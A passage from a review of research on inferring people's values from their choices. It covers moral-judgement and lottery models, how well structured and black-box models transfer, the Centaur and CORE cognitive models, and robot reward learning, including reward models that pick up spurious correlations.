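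*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) provides better evidence from 404 people who each completed at least three sessions of 60 comparisons. Participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The models from two sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (rank correlation −0.12). Random errors at a constant rate would not produce this decline, so some people's weights probably drifted, though not by much on average.

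The drift matters for prediction. The researchers divided participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. A small neural network using the Bradley–Terry rule and trained on one person's answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for people stable in both. For the unstable group, its accuracy also usually fell as people answered more questions after it was trained.

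They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on half of everyone's answers pooled together. It made more errors than the personal models in every group. This is only weak evidence against end-to-end learning, because GPT-2 is very old and could not learn from the pooled data how one person differs from another.

### From predicting judgements to acting on them

In all these studies, researchers had already decided which facts might matter. Even the Moral Machine network received a list of characters rather than a picture of a street, so it could learn only how to combine handcrafted features. A real hospital or road presents many facts that nobody has listed. Six of the 20 people Keswani and colleagues interviewed lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and some said more information about the patients might change their minds.

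In *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023) reviewed 277 studies and concluded that standard choice models leave out much of moral decision-making, including duties, emotions and rules of thumb. They recommend combining these models with machine learning, which they found predicts better. But the machine-learning studies they reviewed covered choices in general, so the review doesn't show that machine learning predicts moral choices better when data are scarce.

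Predicting moral judgements more accurately would not establish that a system should act on the predictions. The final Moral Machine model has negative weights for saving homeless people over others and large people over athletes. These weights help it predict what visitors to the website chose, but few people would want a car to follow them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants in the third experiment may have assumed that the lower-valued person was at fault in order to justify a choice they already wanted to make. If so, the model has learned a bias that some of those participants might reject on reflection. As with the refused coin bet, their choices alone are not enough to tell whether they would.

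Unstable answers raise a similar problem. Many participants in the 404-person study relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what they cared about, in which case a system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired, in which case it should follow the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

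Researchers are now eliciting preferences about heart transplants too, for example in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026). Respondents in this field may have a stake in the result. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) gives the example of transplant centres asked whether one-year or five-year survival should count for more. Each centre has a reason to choose the measure that makes its record look better, so a model could predict the answers perfectly without learning anything about the centres' ethical priorities.

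## Tests on new tasks and new groups of people

Most of the comparisons so far used test choices that closely resembled the training choices. The 2015 gambling contest scored entries on new problems, but the organisers generated them by the same procedure as the training problems and recruited students from the same two universities. Such a test can overstate how well a flexible model would predict choices elsewhere, because patterns peculiar to one dataset improve its predictions on both the training and test choices. Suppose 1,000 people answer the same 28 questions and a researcher sets aside a tenth of the answers. A model can predict that tenth well by memorising the average answer to each question, yet be unable to predict answers to a 29th. A system that infers values will often face new questions, or people unlike those it learned from.

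### New lotteries

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, studied this problem with certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people treat as equal to a lottery. Someone who values a coin flip for $10 at $3 would swap it for $4 but not for $2. The data came from 14 earlier papers and covered 44 subject pools, or groups of participants, with an average of about 2,750 answers per pool. One paper supplied 30 of the pools, each from a different country. Every lottery had two possible prizes.

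One of the two economic models was expected utility theory, with a single adjustable number for how curved the utility of money is. The other was a version of prospect theory with four. Two of them set the value curves for gains and losses, and two turn a probability p into a weight:

w(p) = δ × p^γ / (δ × p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, for example, a 10% chance counts as 18% and a 90% chance as 75%. The "black boxes" were a random forest and kernel regression, which bases its predictions on the answers to similar lotteries. Their only inputs were the prizes and the probability.

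When Andrews and colleagues trained and tested the models within one pool, each black box beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 pools, though prospect theory's error was on average only 6% higher than the random forest's. They then trained each model on one pool and tested it on another, for all 1,892 ordered pairs of pools, and discarded the lowest and highest 5% of the errors to get a forecast interval. If new pools are drawn in the same way as these 44, a model's error on a new pair has at least an 86% chance of falling inside this interval.

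| Model | Error in a new pool, in dollars | Error relative to the best model fitted to the new pool |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

The lower ends are almost the same, but the upper ends for the black boxes are about twice as high in dollars. The random forest still beat prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but it was rarely much better, and in the worst case its error was over 32 times prospect theory's. Andrews and colleagues also found that the black boxes transferred worse when tuned on held-out answers from the training pool than when left at their default settings.

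Some errors were very large even with structure. If the intervals include all pairs, the largest error exceeds $22,000 for expected utility and $42,000 for the random forest, presumably because a few studies used far larger prizes than the rest.

### Why the black boxes transferred badly

Learning the quirks of one group of people does not seem to explain why the black boxes did badly. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation on the 30-country study, in which nearly all subject pools valued the same 28 lotteries. If it were right, the black boxes should have done badly here too, but the forecast intervals for the error in dollars were almost indistinguishable across the models.

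They then split the same study by lottery instead of by country, training each model on everyone's answers to one lottery and testing it on another. The economic models now transferred much better, and their lead was larger than in the main comparison.

So the black boxes failed mainly at extrapolating to new lotteries. Andrews and colleagues give a small example. Suppose a model sees a single answer, which values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A decision tree trained on it predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory with u(x) = x^0.576 also fits this answer, because 0.5 × 10^0.576 = 3^0.576. Now someone values a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and otherwise $10. The tree still predicts $3, which is less than the worst prize. The utility curve predicts about $10.90, and the answer in the example is $11. (The paper gives a more curved utility, which doesn't fit the first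 answer but makes nearly the same prediction for the second.)

The lotteries alone also predict much of the black boxes' disadvantage. A second random forest, given only facts about the training and test lotteries, predicted the ratio of the first one's error to prospect theory's with 70% less squared error than always guessing the average ratio. In three pools, the lotteries varied only in their probabilities, not their prizes. When Andrews and colleagues trained on one of those pools, the first random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for the other pools.

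A pool from the 30-country study contains thousands of answers but at most 28 different lotteries, so the sample size for learning how value depends on prizes and probabilities is closer to 28. Asking more people the same questions reduces noise in the average answers but does little to help a flexible model overtake a structured one on new questions. The main intervals probably understate the problem, because in 870 of the 1,892 pairs both pools came from the 30-country study and so had almost the same lotteries.

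More varied training data should help the black-box models, and the gap narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained on three pools at once. They left hybrid models for later work, but BEAST-GB, a hybrid, kept most of its accuracy on experiments outside its training data.

### When the people behave differently

A model that extrapolates well to new lotteries may still predict poorly for new people who answer differently. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared the 2015 contest, whose participants were students in Israeli laboratories, with choices13k, whose participants were online workers in the United States. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on both. The table gives errors on the same scale as the contest scores.

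| Model | Training data | Score on contest test problems | Score on choices13k test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Contest | 0.98 | 2.53 |
| Random forest with psychological features | Contest | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | Contest | 0.53 | 2.77 |
| Network pretrained on BEAST | choices13k | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Network without pretraining | choices13k | 1.94 | 1.30 |

The network that best predicted the students' choices was the worst at predicting the online workers' choices. Training on choices13k, which has about a hundred times as many problems as the laboratory dataset, did not produce a network that predicted the laboratory choices well either. If the two datasets recorded the same behaviour, a network trained on the larger one should have predicted the smaller one well.

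BEAST did almost as badly online as the network, so a handcrafted theory does not protect against this kind of change. Pretraining on BEAST helped the online-trained network predict the students, but BEAST's designers had fitted its settings to the contest's training problems, so the pretraining partly amounted to giving the network laboratory data.

The two datasets have few gambles in common, so Thomas and colleagues could not directly compare people's answers. Instead, they used two networks, one trained on each dataset, to predict the choices13k problems, and looked for features that explained where the predictions differed. In a linear regression, the raw prizes and probabilities explained only 12% of the variance. Adding handcrafted features raised this to 58%. The most useful features measured how clearly one gamble was better than the other. A standard method for explaining neural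 networks, which scores the importance of each raw input, did not straightforwardly lead to these features.

The difference was largest when one gamble dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount and a better chance of reaching some amounts. In the laboratory, usually between 84% and 100% of participants chose the dominating gamble. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

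Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were making noisier decisions, and they described the noise with two numbers. Some participants guess. The rest choose as the students would, but with weaker tendencies:

online share = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × S(0.62 × log-odds of the laboratory share)

The log-odds of a share p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and S turns log-odds back into a share. If 95% of students would choose a gamble, the multiplier of 0.62 lowers this to 86%, and the guessing then lowers it to 76%.

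This correction lowered the contest-trained network's score on the choices13k test problems from 2.77 to 1.53, closing well over half the gap to the networks trained on choices13k. Thomas and colleagues fitted the correction's two numbers to choices13k, which gave the corrected network an advantage over the other contest-trained models. But two numbers can't encode much about 13,000 problems, so noise is a good explanation for much of the difference.

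The cause of the noise is less certain. The data record only the share of people who chose each gamble, so we can't tell whether a quarter of the workers always guessed or everyone guessed a quarter of the time. Workers may also have cared little about their small bonus. Students aren't necessarily more careful, since Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which online workers did better than laboratory participants on an attention check.

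### Noise that looks like weak preference

A program that infers values from such choices could mistake carelessness for indifference. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in utility between the two options. Suppose 99% of careful people would choose A over B, and 60% would choose C over D. The utility differences are then 4.6 and 0.41. If people answer with the noise that Thomas and colleagues estimated, the shares become 82% and 55%, and the program infers differences of 1.5 and 0.18. It still ranks each pair correctly, but it shrinks the strong preference to a third of its true size and the weak one to 45%, so it may get trade-offs between them wrong. If it pools a careful group with a careless one, the careless group's preferences also count for less.

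More answers from the same people would not correct these sizes. A handcrafted guessing term can correct them, but the designer needs to know the right rate of guessing for each group. Christiano and colleagues, for example, built a 10% chance of a random answer into their reward model. Questions with an obvious answer can help measure the rate. Hardly anyone could want a dominated gamble, so how often people choose one indicates how often they are careless. This works only because the designer assumes that such choices are mistakes.

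The same problem affects theories that researchers discover with large networks. The mixture of theories that Peterson and colleagues built from choices13k predicts a fixed choice probability whenever one gamble dominates the other. Thomas and colleagues point out that this part of the model may describe the online workers rather than people in general.

### Centaur

Pretraining may be the strongest alternative to handwritten theory, because what a network learns about people from vast amounts of text might carry over to new tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a model called Centaur.

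Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text. Each transcript contained the instructions, what one participant saw, and what that participant chose. The collection, Psych-101, has over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers kept the original model fixed and trained additional parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, to predict the choices. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

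The score was the negative log-likelihood, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. Lower scores are better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
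| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

The specialised models were 14 handcrafted models from psychology, including a version of prospect theory. Centaur beat them in all but one of the experiments for which the researchers had a specialised model.

The first row is the easier kind of held-out test, because Centaur had trained on other participants in the same experiments. The next three rows are harder. In the second row, people had to learn which of several routes led to rewards. Centaur had trained on a version about spaceships and was tested on one about magic carpets. In the third, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs, and Centaur had trained on similar tasks with two options and with more than three. The fourth row tested logical reasoning, and Centaur's training data contained no such tasks.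 Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted choices well in six further kinds of experiment, including moral dilemmas, while a version built on a model with 8 billion parameters transferred less reliably.

These results reverse the pattern that Andrews and colleagues found. On the task with three options, the flexible model transferred well and the handcrafted one scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 from guessing at random. But the comparison favoured Centaur in one way, because its input included each participant's earlier choices in the session, so it could adjust its predictions to the individual. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model a single set of parameters for all participants. Specialised models with parameters that vary between people, like the hierarchical model of moral judgement described earlier, might have done better.

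### A readable model built with Centaur's help

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a small model. In an earlier experiment, fewer than 100 participants had chosen between pairs of products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product good or bad.

Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the participants' choices. One of its explanations was that people choose the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if the products are tied. Written as a formula, this rule fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. Binz and colleagues then applied scientific regret minimization, using Centaur as the accurate network. They examined the ten choices where Centaur's predictions were most improved over the rule's. In all ten, the participant had chosen the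 product with fewer good ratings, apparently because a more reliable expert liked it.

They therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend of counting and following the best expert:

weight of an expert's rating = σ × r + (1 − σ) × 1

Here r is 1 for the most reliable expert and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for the others, and σ is fitted to each participant. Suppose only the best expert likes product A, and only the two least reliable experts like product B. A scores 1 whatever σ is. If σ is 0.5, B scores 1.19, so the participant tends to choose B. If σ is 0.8, B scores only 0.70, so the participant tends to choose A.

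Binz and colleagues compared the models by AIC, a measure of fit that penalises adjustable parameters. Lower scores are better. DeepSeek-R1's rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the blend 71.7. The blend, which anyone can read, therefore matched Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters. But the researchers designed the blend after looking at choices by the same participants they scored it on, so it still needs a test on new people.

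They conclude that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings. But the blend is also a weighted sum. The main difference from the original study's version is that the weights vary between people, whereas the original fixed them at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The evidence counts against those particular weights more than against the idea that people add up weighted ratings.

This use of Centaur may matter more for value inference than Centaur's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues needed millions of decisions to train the network they used to find flaws in their moral model. Here, a pretrained model served the same purpose for a small experiment, although its training data included other participants in that experiment.

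### What happened when critics changed the task

Several researchers have argued that Centaur predicts choices without using the task the way people do. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when it received no information about the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when the earlier choices were removed. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one.

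Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, chose the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each round.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices, leaving only a string of letters.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J.

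Centaur predicted worse after every change, so it did use the missing information. But it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the false ones. With only the string of letters, it beat them on two.

The test with the string of letters is the most informative. A model given no information about prizes, products or payoffs can't be predicting from what people want. If it still beats a specialised model, then either habits explain many of the choices or the specialised model is a weak baseline, and probably both are true. The test with false instructions is less informative. Liu and Ding argue that a model that understood the instructions would always answer J. But the participants never saw that instruction and their recorded choices didn't follow it, so a model meant to predict those choices should arguably ignore it.

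Centaur never trained on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without warning. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that a specialised model predicted people's choices on this test better than Centaur. When Centaur did the task itself, it was less accurate than people and kept following old rules for too long. On a simpler task in which the better option switches partway through, some of its simulated runs never adapted. These failures suggest that Centaur's success on the magic carpets and the third option depended on how closely those tasks resembled its training data.

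Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition. They found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A program that only has to predict choices may not need human limits, but they matter more for one that has to tell mistakes from preferences, because many mistakes come from those limits. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) therefore looks at patterns of error as well as accuracy. In simulations of the spaceship task, however, Centaur did reproduce the range of human strategies, from repeating whatever had just been rewarded to planning ahead.

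Marcel Binz, one of Centaur's developers, conceded to The New York Times (2025) that the model does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, but he hoped it could serve as a benchmark for such theories. For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's team about Liu and Ding's results but received no response before publication.

The argument about sequences matters for value inference even if Centaur's predictions are excellent. Someone who presses J because they pressed J last time reveals little about whether they prefer the option it selects. If a reward model learns this habit as part of the person's utility, it will recommend whatever they happened to choose first.

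### A smaller model from two of Centaur's developers

In October 2026, two members of the Centaur team published a much smaller alternative. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built a model called CORE from established ideas about memory. Like Centaur, CORE reads a transcript of the experiment and predicts each choice. At every step, it does the following:

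1. It lets its existing memories fade, at a rate that depends on what it is reading.
2. It uses what remains to predict the current input.
3. It stores the difference between the prediction and the input, so it doesn't store again what it already knows.
4. It retrieves the memories most relevant to the current input and passes the result to the next of several layers, the last of which predicts the choice.

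CORE is a hybrid model. Its designers specified how its memory works, and training on 7 million choices from 137 experiments set its parameter values. Centaur has roughly 100,000 times as many parameters, but CORE predicted held-out choices better in 47 of 62 studies.

This looks like a clear win for structure over pretraining, but a third model in the comparison complicates it. Binz and Schulz also trained a Transformer, the standard architecture of language models, in a matching configuration. It had neither CORE's account of memory nor Centaur's pretraining, and it too beat Centaur overall:

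| Model | Total negative log-likelihood on held-out choices |
|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 |
| Transformer | 329,043 |
| Centaur | 389,151 |

Some of CORE's lead over Centaur probably comes from its training data. CORE and the Transformer were trained on other sessions from these studies, and the collection is newer than the one used for the original Centaur. The Transformer is therefore a fairer comparison, and CORE outperformed it in all 62 studies.

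Binz and Schulz then removed CORE's parts one at a time. Using a single layer instead of several raised the error by 38%. Removing forgetting raised it by 5%, and storing raw inputs instead of prediction errors raised it by less than 2%. Depth, which ordinary neural networks also have, therefore mattered most, and the assumptions more specific to psychology helped much less.

CORE represents text as speech sounds. When Binz and Schulz replaced these with the word fragments that language models normally use, CORE needed over 150 times as many parameters to represent them. That version fitted the training choices better but predicted held-out choices worse, which illustrates the trade-off between bias and variance.

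CORE's weakest area was language and social judgement. In simulations, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects that earlier studies had found in people, but only 7 of 12 in this area. For example, it did not reproduce how rewording a moral dilemma changes people's answers. Binz and Schulz suggest that such tasks rely on knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory, which CORE lacks because it was trained only on transcripts of experiments. Many choices that matter for inferring values are also of this kind, so pretraining may be hardest to replace for them.

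### Language models as a source of assumptions

A language model can also supply the prior for a smaller model instead of making the predictions itself. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate many learning and decision problems like those people meet in everyday life. They then trained a network to solve such problems, which gave it a prior based on the patterns the problems share. Across 15 experiments, the resulting model predicted people's choices better than several established psychological models.

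This approach resembles pretraining on BEAST, except that the simulated data describe the world people live in rather than how they choose. It assumes that people are well adapted to their environment. A designer no longer has to write the prior by hand, but the prior is harder to inspect because it depends on which problems the language model tends to generate.

Language models have a more direct advantage when the options are described in words. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, collected choices between lotteries described in ordinary language. Language models fine-tuned on these choices predicted them better than hybrids that used behavioural theory, the reverse of what Plonsky and colleagues had found for lotteries described with numbers. One likely reason is that theories such as BEAST need exact prizes and probabilities.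 A phrase like "a slim chance of a large prize" has to be converted into numbers first, and the conversion can lose the effect of the wording on people's choices.

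## Experiments in teaching robots a reward

The models of lotteries and moral dilemmas started from a short list of facts that researchers had chosen. A robot arm carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop instead receives dozens of numbers, such as the positions of its joints and of nearby objects, and most of them are irrelevant to what its owner wants. End-to-end learning from these raw inputs is a real alternative, so robotics is a good place to test whether supplying features helps.

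### One demonstration, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. A person shows the robot example paths, and a program searches for a reward that makes those paths likely choices. The most common version applies the softmax rule to whole paths, so a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the program adjusts the weights until the paths it predicts have the same average feature values as the example paths.

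Suppose a person can carry the cup along a straight path over the laptop or a curved path around it, and takes the curved path. A reward of −2 for passing over the laptop makes this choice 88% likely, but so does a reward of +2 for moving in a curve. If someone then takes the laptop away, the first reward makes both paths equally likely, while the second still makes the curved path 88% likely. Moving the laptop would therefore distinguish the two explanations, whereas repeating the same demonstration would not. With dozens of raw inputs, however, there are far more than two explanations to rule out.

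### Teaching features before the reward

Bobu and colleagues call their method feature expansive reward learning. It has five steps:

1. The person places the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and guides it away until the distance feels safe. This recorded movement is a feature trace.
2. The program pairs up the positions in the trace. In each pair, the earlier position should have the higher feature value.
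3. A small neural network learns to score positions so that the scores match these orderings, using the Bradley–Terry rule. Training also pushes the starts of all traces towards one shared value and the ends towards another.
4. The person repeats this for each feature the robot lacks.
5. The program fits one weight per feature, from demonstrations or corrections. After a correction, it changes only the weight of the feature that the person's push altered most.

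A trace of 31 positions, about the average in these experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs. These pairs are far from independent because they all come from one movement, but they still provide a lot of information for a few seconds' work. Comparing clips of behaviour provides information much more slowly. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues estimated in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that a person doing this provides only a few hundred bits per hour.

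Experts used the method to teach six features to a real arm with seven joints. Four traces were enough to teach the distance to the table or the laptop. With ten traces, the most complex feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, had only roughly the right shape. The researchers also had to handcraft the inputs. Given all 97 inputs, the network often picked up accidental correlations, so they cut the inputs to 36 and trained each feature on either positions or orientations.

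### The comparison with a deep network

The baseline was a neural network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations. In the hardest test, the true reward depended on three features: distance to the table, to the laptop and to a person. Bobu and colleagues' method used up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations (about 1,120 recorded positions), while the baseline used up to 30 demonstrations (about 1,920).

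The researchers rescaled each learned reward to run from 0 to 1 and calculated its mean squared error at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. They also planned paths with each learned reward and scored those paths with the true reward. When the true reward depended on two or three features, their method usually had the lower error and planned better paths. When it depended only on height above the table, the baseline learned a good reward given enough demonstrations, and its paths were as good as those from their method.

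In another experiment, Bobu and colleagues' method and the baseline both started with two known features and lacked a third. Their method had a lower error at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. The baseline's error did not fall steadily as demonstrations were added, so the experiment does not indicate where the crossover point might be.

The results were weaker when novices taught the features. Because of the pandemic, the 12 volunteers, all with technical backgrounds, used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. Each gave ten traces for each of three features. The learned features were much closer to the experts' than to random ones. When the robot lacked only one feature, combining a novice's version with experts' corrections still beat the baseline. But when all the features came from novices, the method had no significant advantage, presumably because the errors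 in several features added up.

The baseline had better data in this comparison because experts had recorded its demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers told the novices which features to teach, whereas someone at home would have to work out what the robot was missing.

Neural networks learned these features from people, so the gain can't come from formulas an engineer wrote. It comes from dividing the problem, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few properties and that people can teach each one separately. The traces may also have helped by covering bad positions, such as right above the laptop, which good demonstrations avoid. The baseline never received the traces, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from this extra information.

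### Accurate reward models that produce bad behaviour

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that merely accompanies the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that reward models can make this mistake even with a lot of data. They used three simulated tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching a patient's itch. A program compared pairs of runs according to the true reward, and a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 of these comparisons. The researchers then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the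 true one.

| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data. In the feeding data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed distance. It scored a spoon 5 centimetres behind the mouth (−5) above one at the mouth (0). In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour above the good robot's behaviour, so the fault was in the reward rather than in how well the robot had learned to pursue it.

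The data were less varied than the figure of 52,326 comparisons makes them sound. That is exactly the number of pairs that 324 runs produce, and the test set consisted of all 1,770 pairs from 60 other runs. More comparisons of the same runs would add little, as with the subject pools that all valued the same 28 lotteries.

The reaching robot did much better when the reward model no longer received joint angles and speeds, which don't affect the true reward. Removing them did not help with feeding, where the misleading input was the distance itself. In separate feeding runs, hiding information about the food from the reward model cut success from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either.

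The scratching task provides the best evidence for handcrafted features. More data, a larger network, perfect answers and the removal of irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch. Adding one feature, which recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratching movement, greatly improved performance. The network already received all the quantities that define this feature but had not learned to combine them.

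These experiments used simulated preferences and mostly fixed datasets. Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, kept collecting comparisons while the program was learning, so a person could mark down a spinning arm as soon as it appeared. Tien and colleagues agree that this may reduce the problem but doubt it would help when the reward model can't observe something that matters.

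### Language models that choose the features

Teaching every feature by hand takes time, and a language model can often guess from one sentence what matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used this to guide a neural network. The network's input was 19 numbers describing the robot arm, a table, a laptop and a person. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", OpenAI's GPT-4o marked which of the numbers were relevant. Training then minimised:

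mismatch with the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when an irrelevant number changes

Here λ sets how strongly training penalises the network for using numbers that GPT-4o considered irrelevant.

In simulation, each person liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 242 possible preferences. The baseline, a similar network that received the instruction but no marks, needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the new method. For a test on real movements, two experts guided a physical arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. On preferences absent from training, the new method's paths fell short of the best available path by 45% less than the baseline's.

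Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the numbers marked irrelevant. This worked well when the marks were correct but badly when GPT-4o supplied them, especially with more demonstrations. Unlike deletion, a penalty lets the data outweigh a wrong mark, as a prior of intermediate strength does.

Demonstrations can also help a language model interpret a vague instruction. If someone says "Stay away", the model can compare their path with the shortest one to infer what they avoided. In tests on six simple preferences, the interpretations it suggested included the right one 76% of the time.

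*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps the reward as a weighted sum of features and has GPT-4o write the features as code. The method, called FLEX, starts from a typed correction. If someone tells the robot not to spill coffee on their laptop, GPT-4o adds a feature for the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes irrelevant features, such as one for a nearby bowl. FLEX then learns the weights from demonstrations.

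The researchers tested FLEX in a simple grid world with simulated demonstrations, on a scale from 0 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best. Over seven kinds of error in the feature list, the average scores were:

| Method | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Only adds features | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Starts with a long list and only removes features | 0.43 | 1.00 |
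| GPT-4o rewrites the whole list in one step | 0.64 | 0.99 |

The last row used the same language model as FLEX, so dividing the problem helped here too.

Twelve people then typed five corrections for each method while watching a simulated arm. The researchers later combined these corrections with experts' demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX recovered the intended reward by the end of the sequence. However, the researchers had told participants which preference to teach and shown them the desired path. All the baselines also used a language model to edit features, so the study compares ways of choosing features and does not show that FLEX beats end-to-end learning.

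The researchers concede that FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but not for personal or counterintuitive ones. A robot can guess that people want to protect their electronics, but it is less likely to guess that someone wants the cup kept away from a particular book. Evidence from the person matters most for these personal preferences.

### Language models that write the reward

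A language model can also write the whole reward as code, leaving people's choices to correct it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, defined the reward as:

reward = prior reward + learned correction

The prior reward may come from GPT-5, an engineer or earlier demonstrations. A neural network learns the correction from comparisons. The network's inputs include the prior reward, much as BEAST-GB's inputs include BEAST's prediction.

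Cao and colleagues compared this with PEBBLE, a standard method that learns the entire reward from comparisons. In most tests, a program answered the questions according to the true reward. When they cut the answers from 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while the versions with GPT-5's code or an engineer's formula stayed at 85% or more. Robots trained on a prior reward alone succeeded at most 60% of the time, so the comparisons were also necessary.

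The prior reward also protected against wrong answers. The table shows success rates on a button-pressing task. The baseline is another method that learns only from comparisons.

| Wrong answers | Baseline | GPT-5's code plus correction | Engineer's formula plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 91% | 99% |
| 15% | 2% | 49% | 46% |

The method still reached 100% success when the researchers reversed the sign of the prior reward, because the network learned that people preferred behaviour with low prior scores. A consistently wrong reward can therefore be a useful input, as BEAST's badly scaled predictions were.

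Real people took part in only one of the learning experiments. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons about a simulated robot opening a window, and the method learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE. The prior in that test was an engineer's formula, the distance from the robot's hand to the object. So the evidence for combining a language model's code with people's choices still comes from simulated answers. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reduces the human role further. A language model writes rewards for a racing game, a second model uses video to compare the resulting drivers, and a person comments only on the best one.

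### When the list of features is incomplete

One objection to handcrafted features is that no list of them is complete, and it applies to all these methods. One reply is that the list can start out incomplete if the robot can detect that a feature is missing.

Bobu and colleagues do this by looking at how efficiently a person's push changes the features the robot already has:

confidence ∝ 1 / (effort of the actual push² − effort of the most efficient push²)

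Suppose the robot's only feature is the cup's height, and someone shoves the arm sideways with an effort of 10. This changes the height slightly, by as much as a downward push with an effort of 1 would have. The confidence is proportional to 1 / (100 − 1), or about 0.01. If the person had pushed almost straight down, so that an effort of 9.9 would have produced the same height change, the confidence would be about 50 times higher. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks for traces of a new feature instead of wrongly treating the push as a correction to the cup's height. FLEX has a simpler check, in which GPT-4o judges whether the current features cover what the person said.

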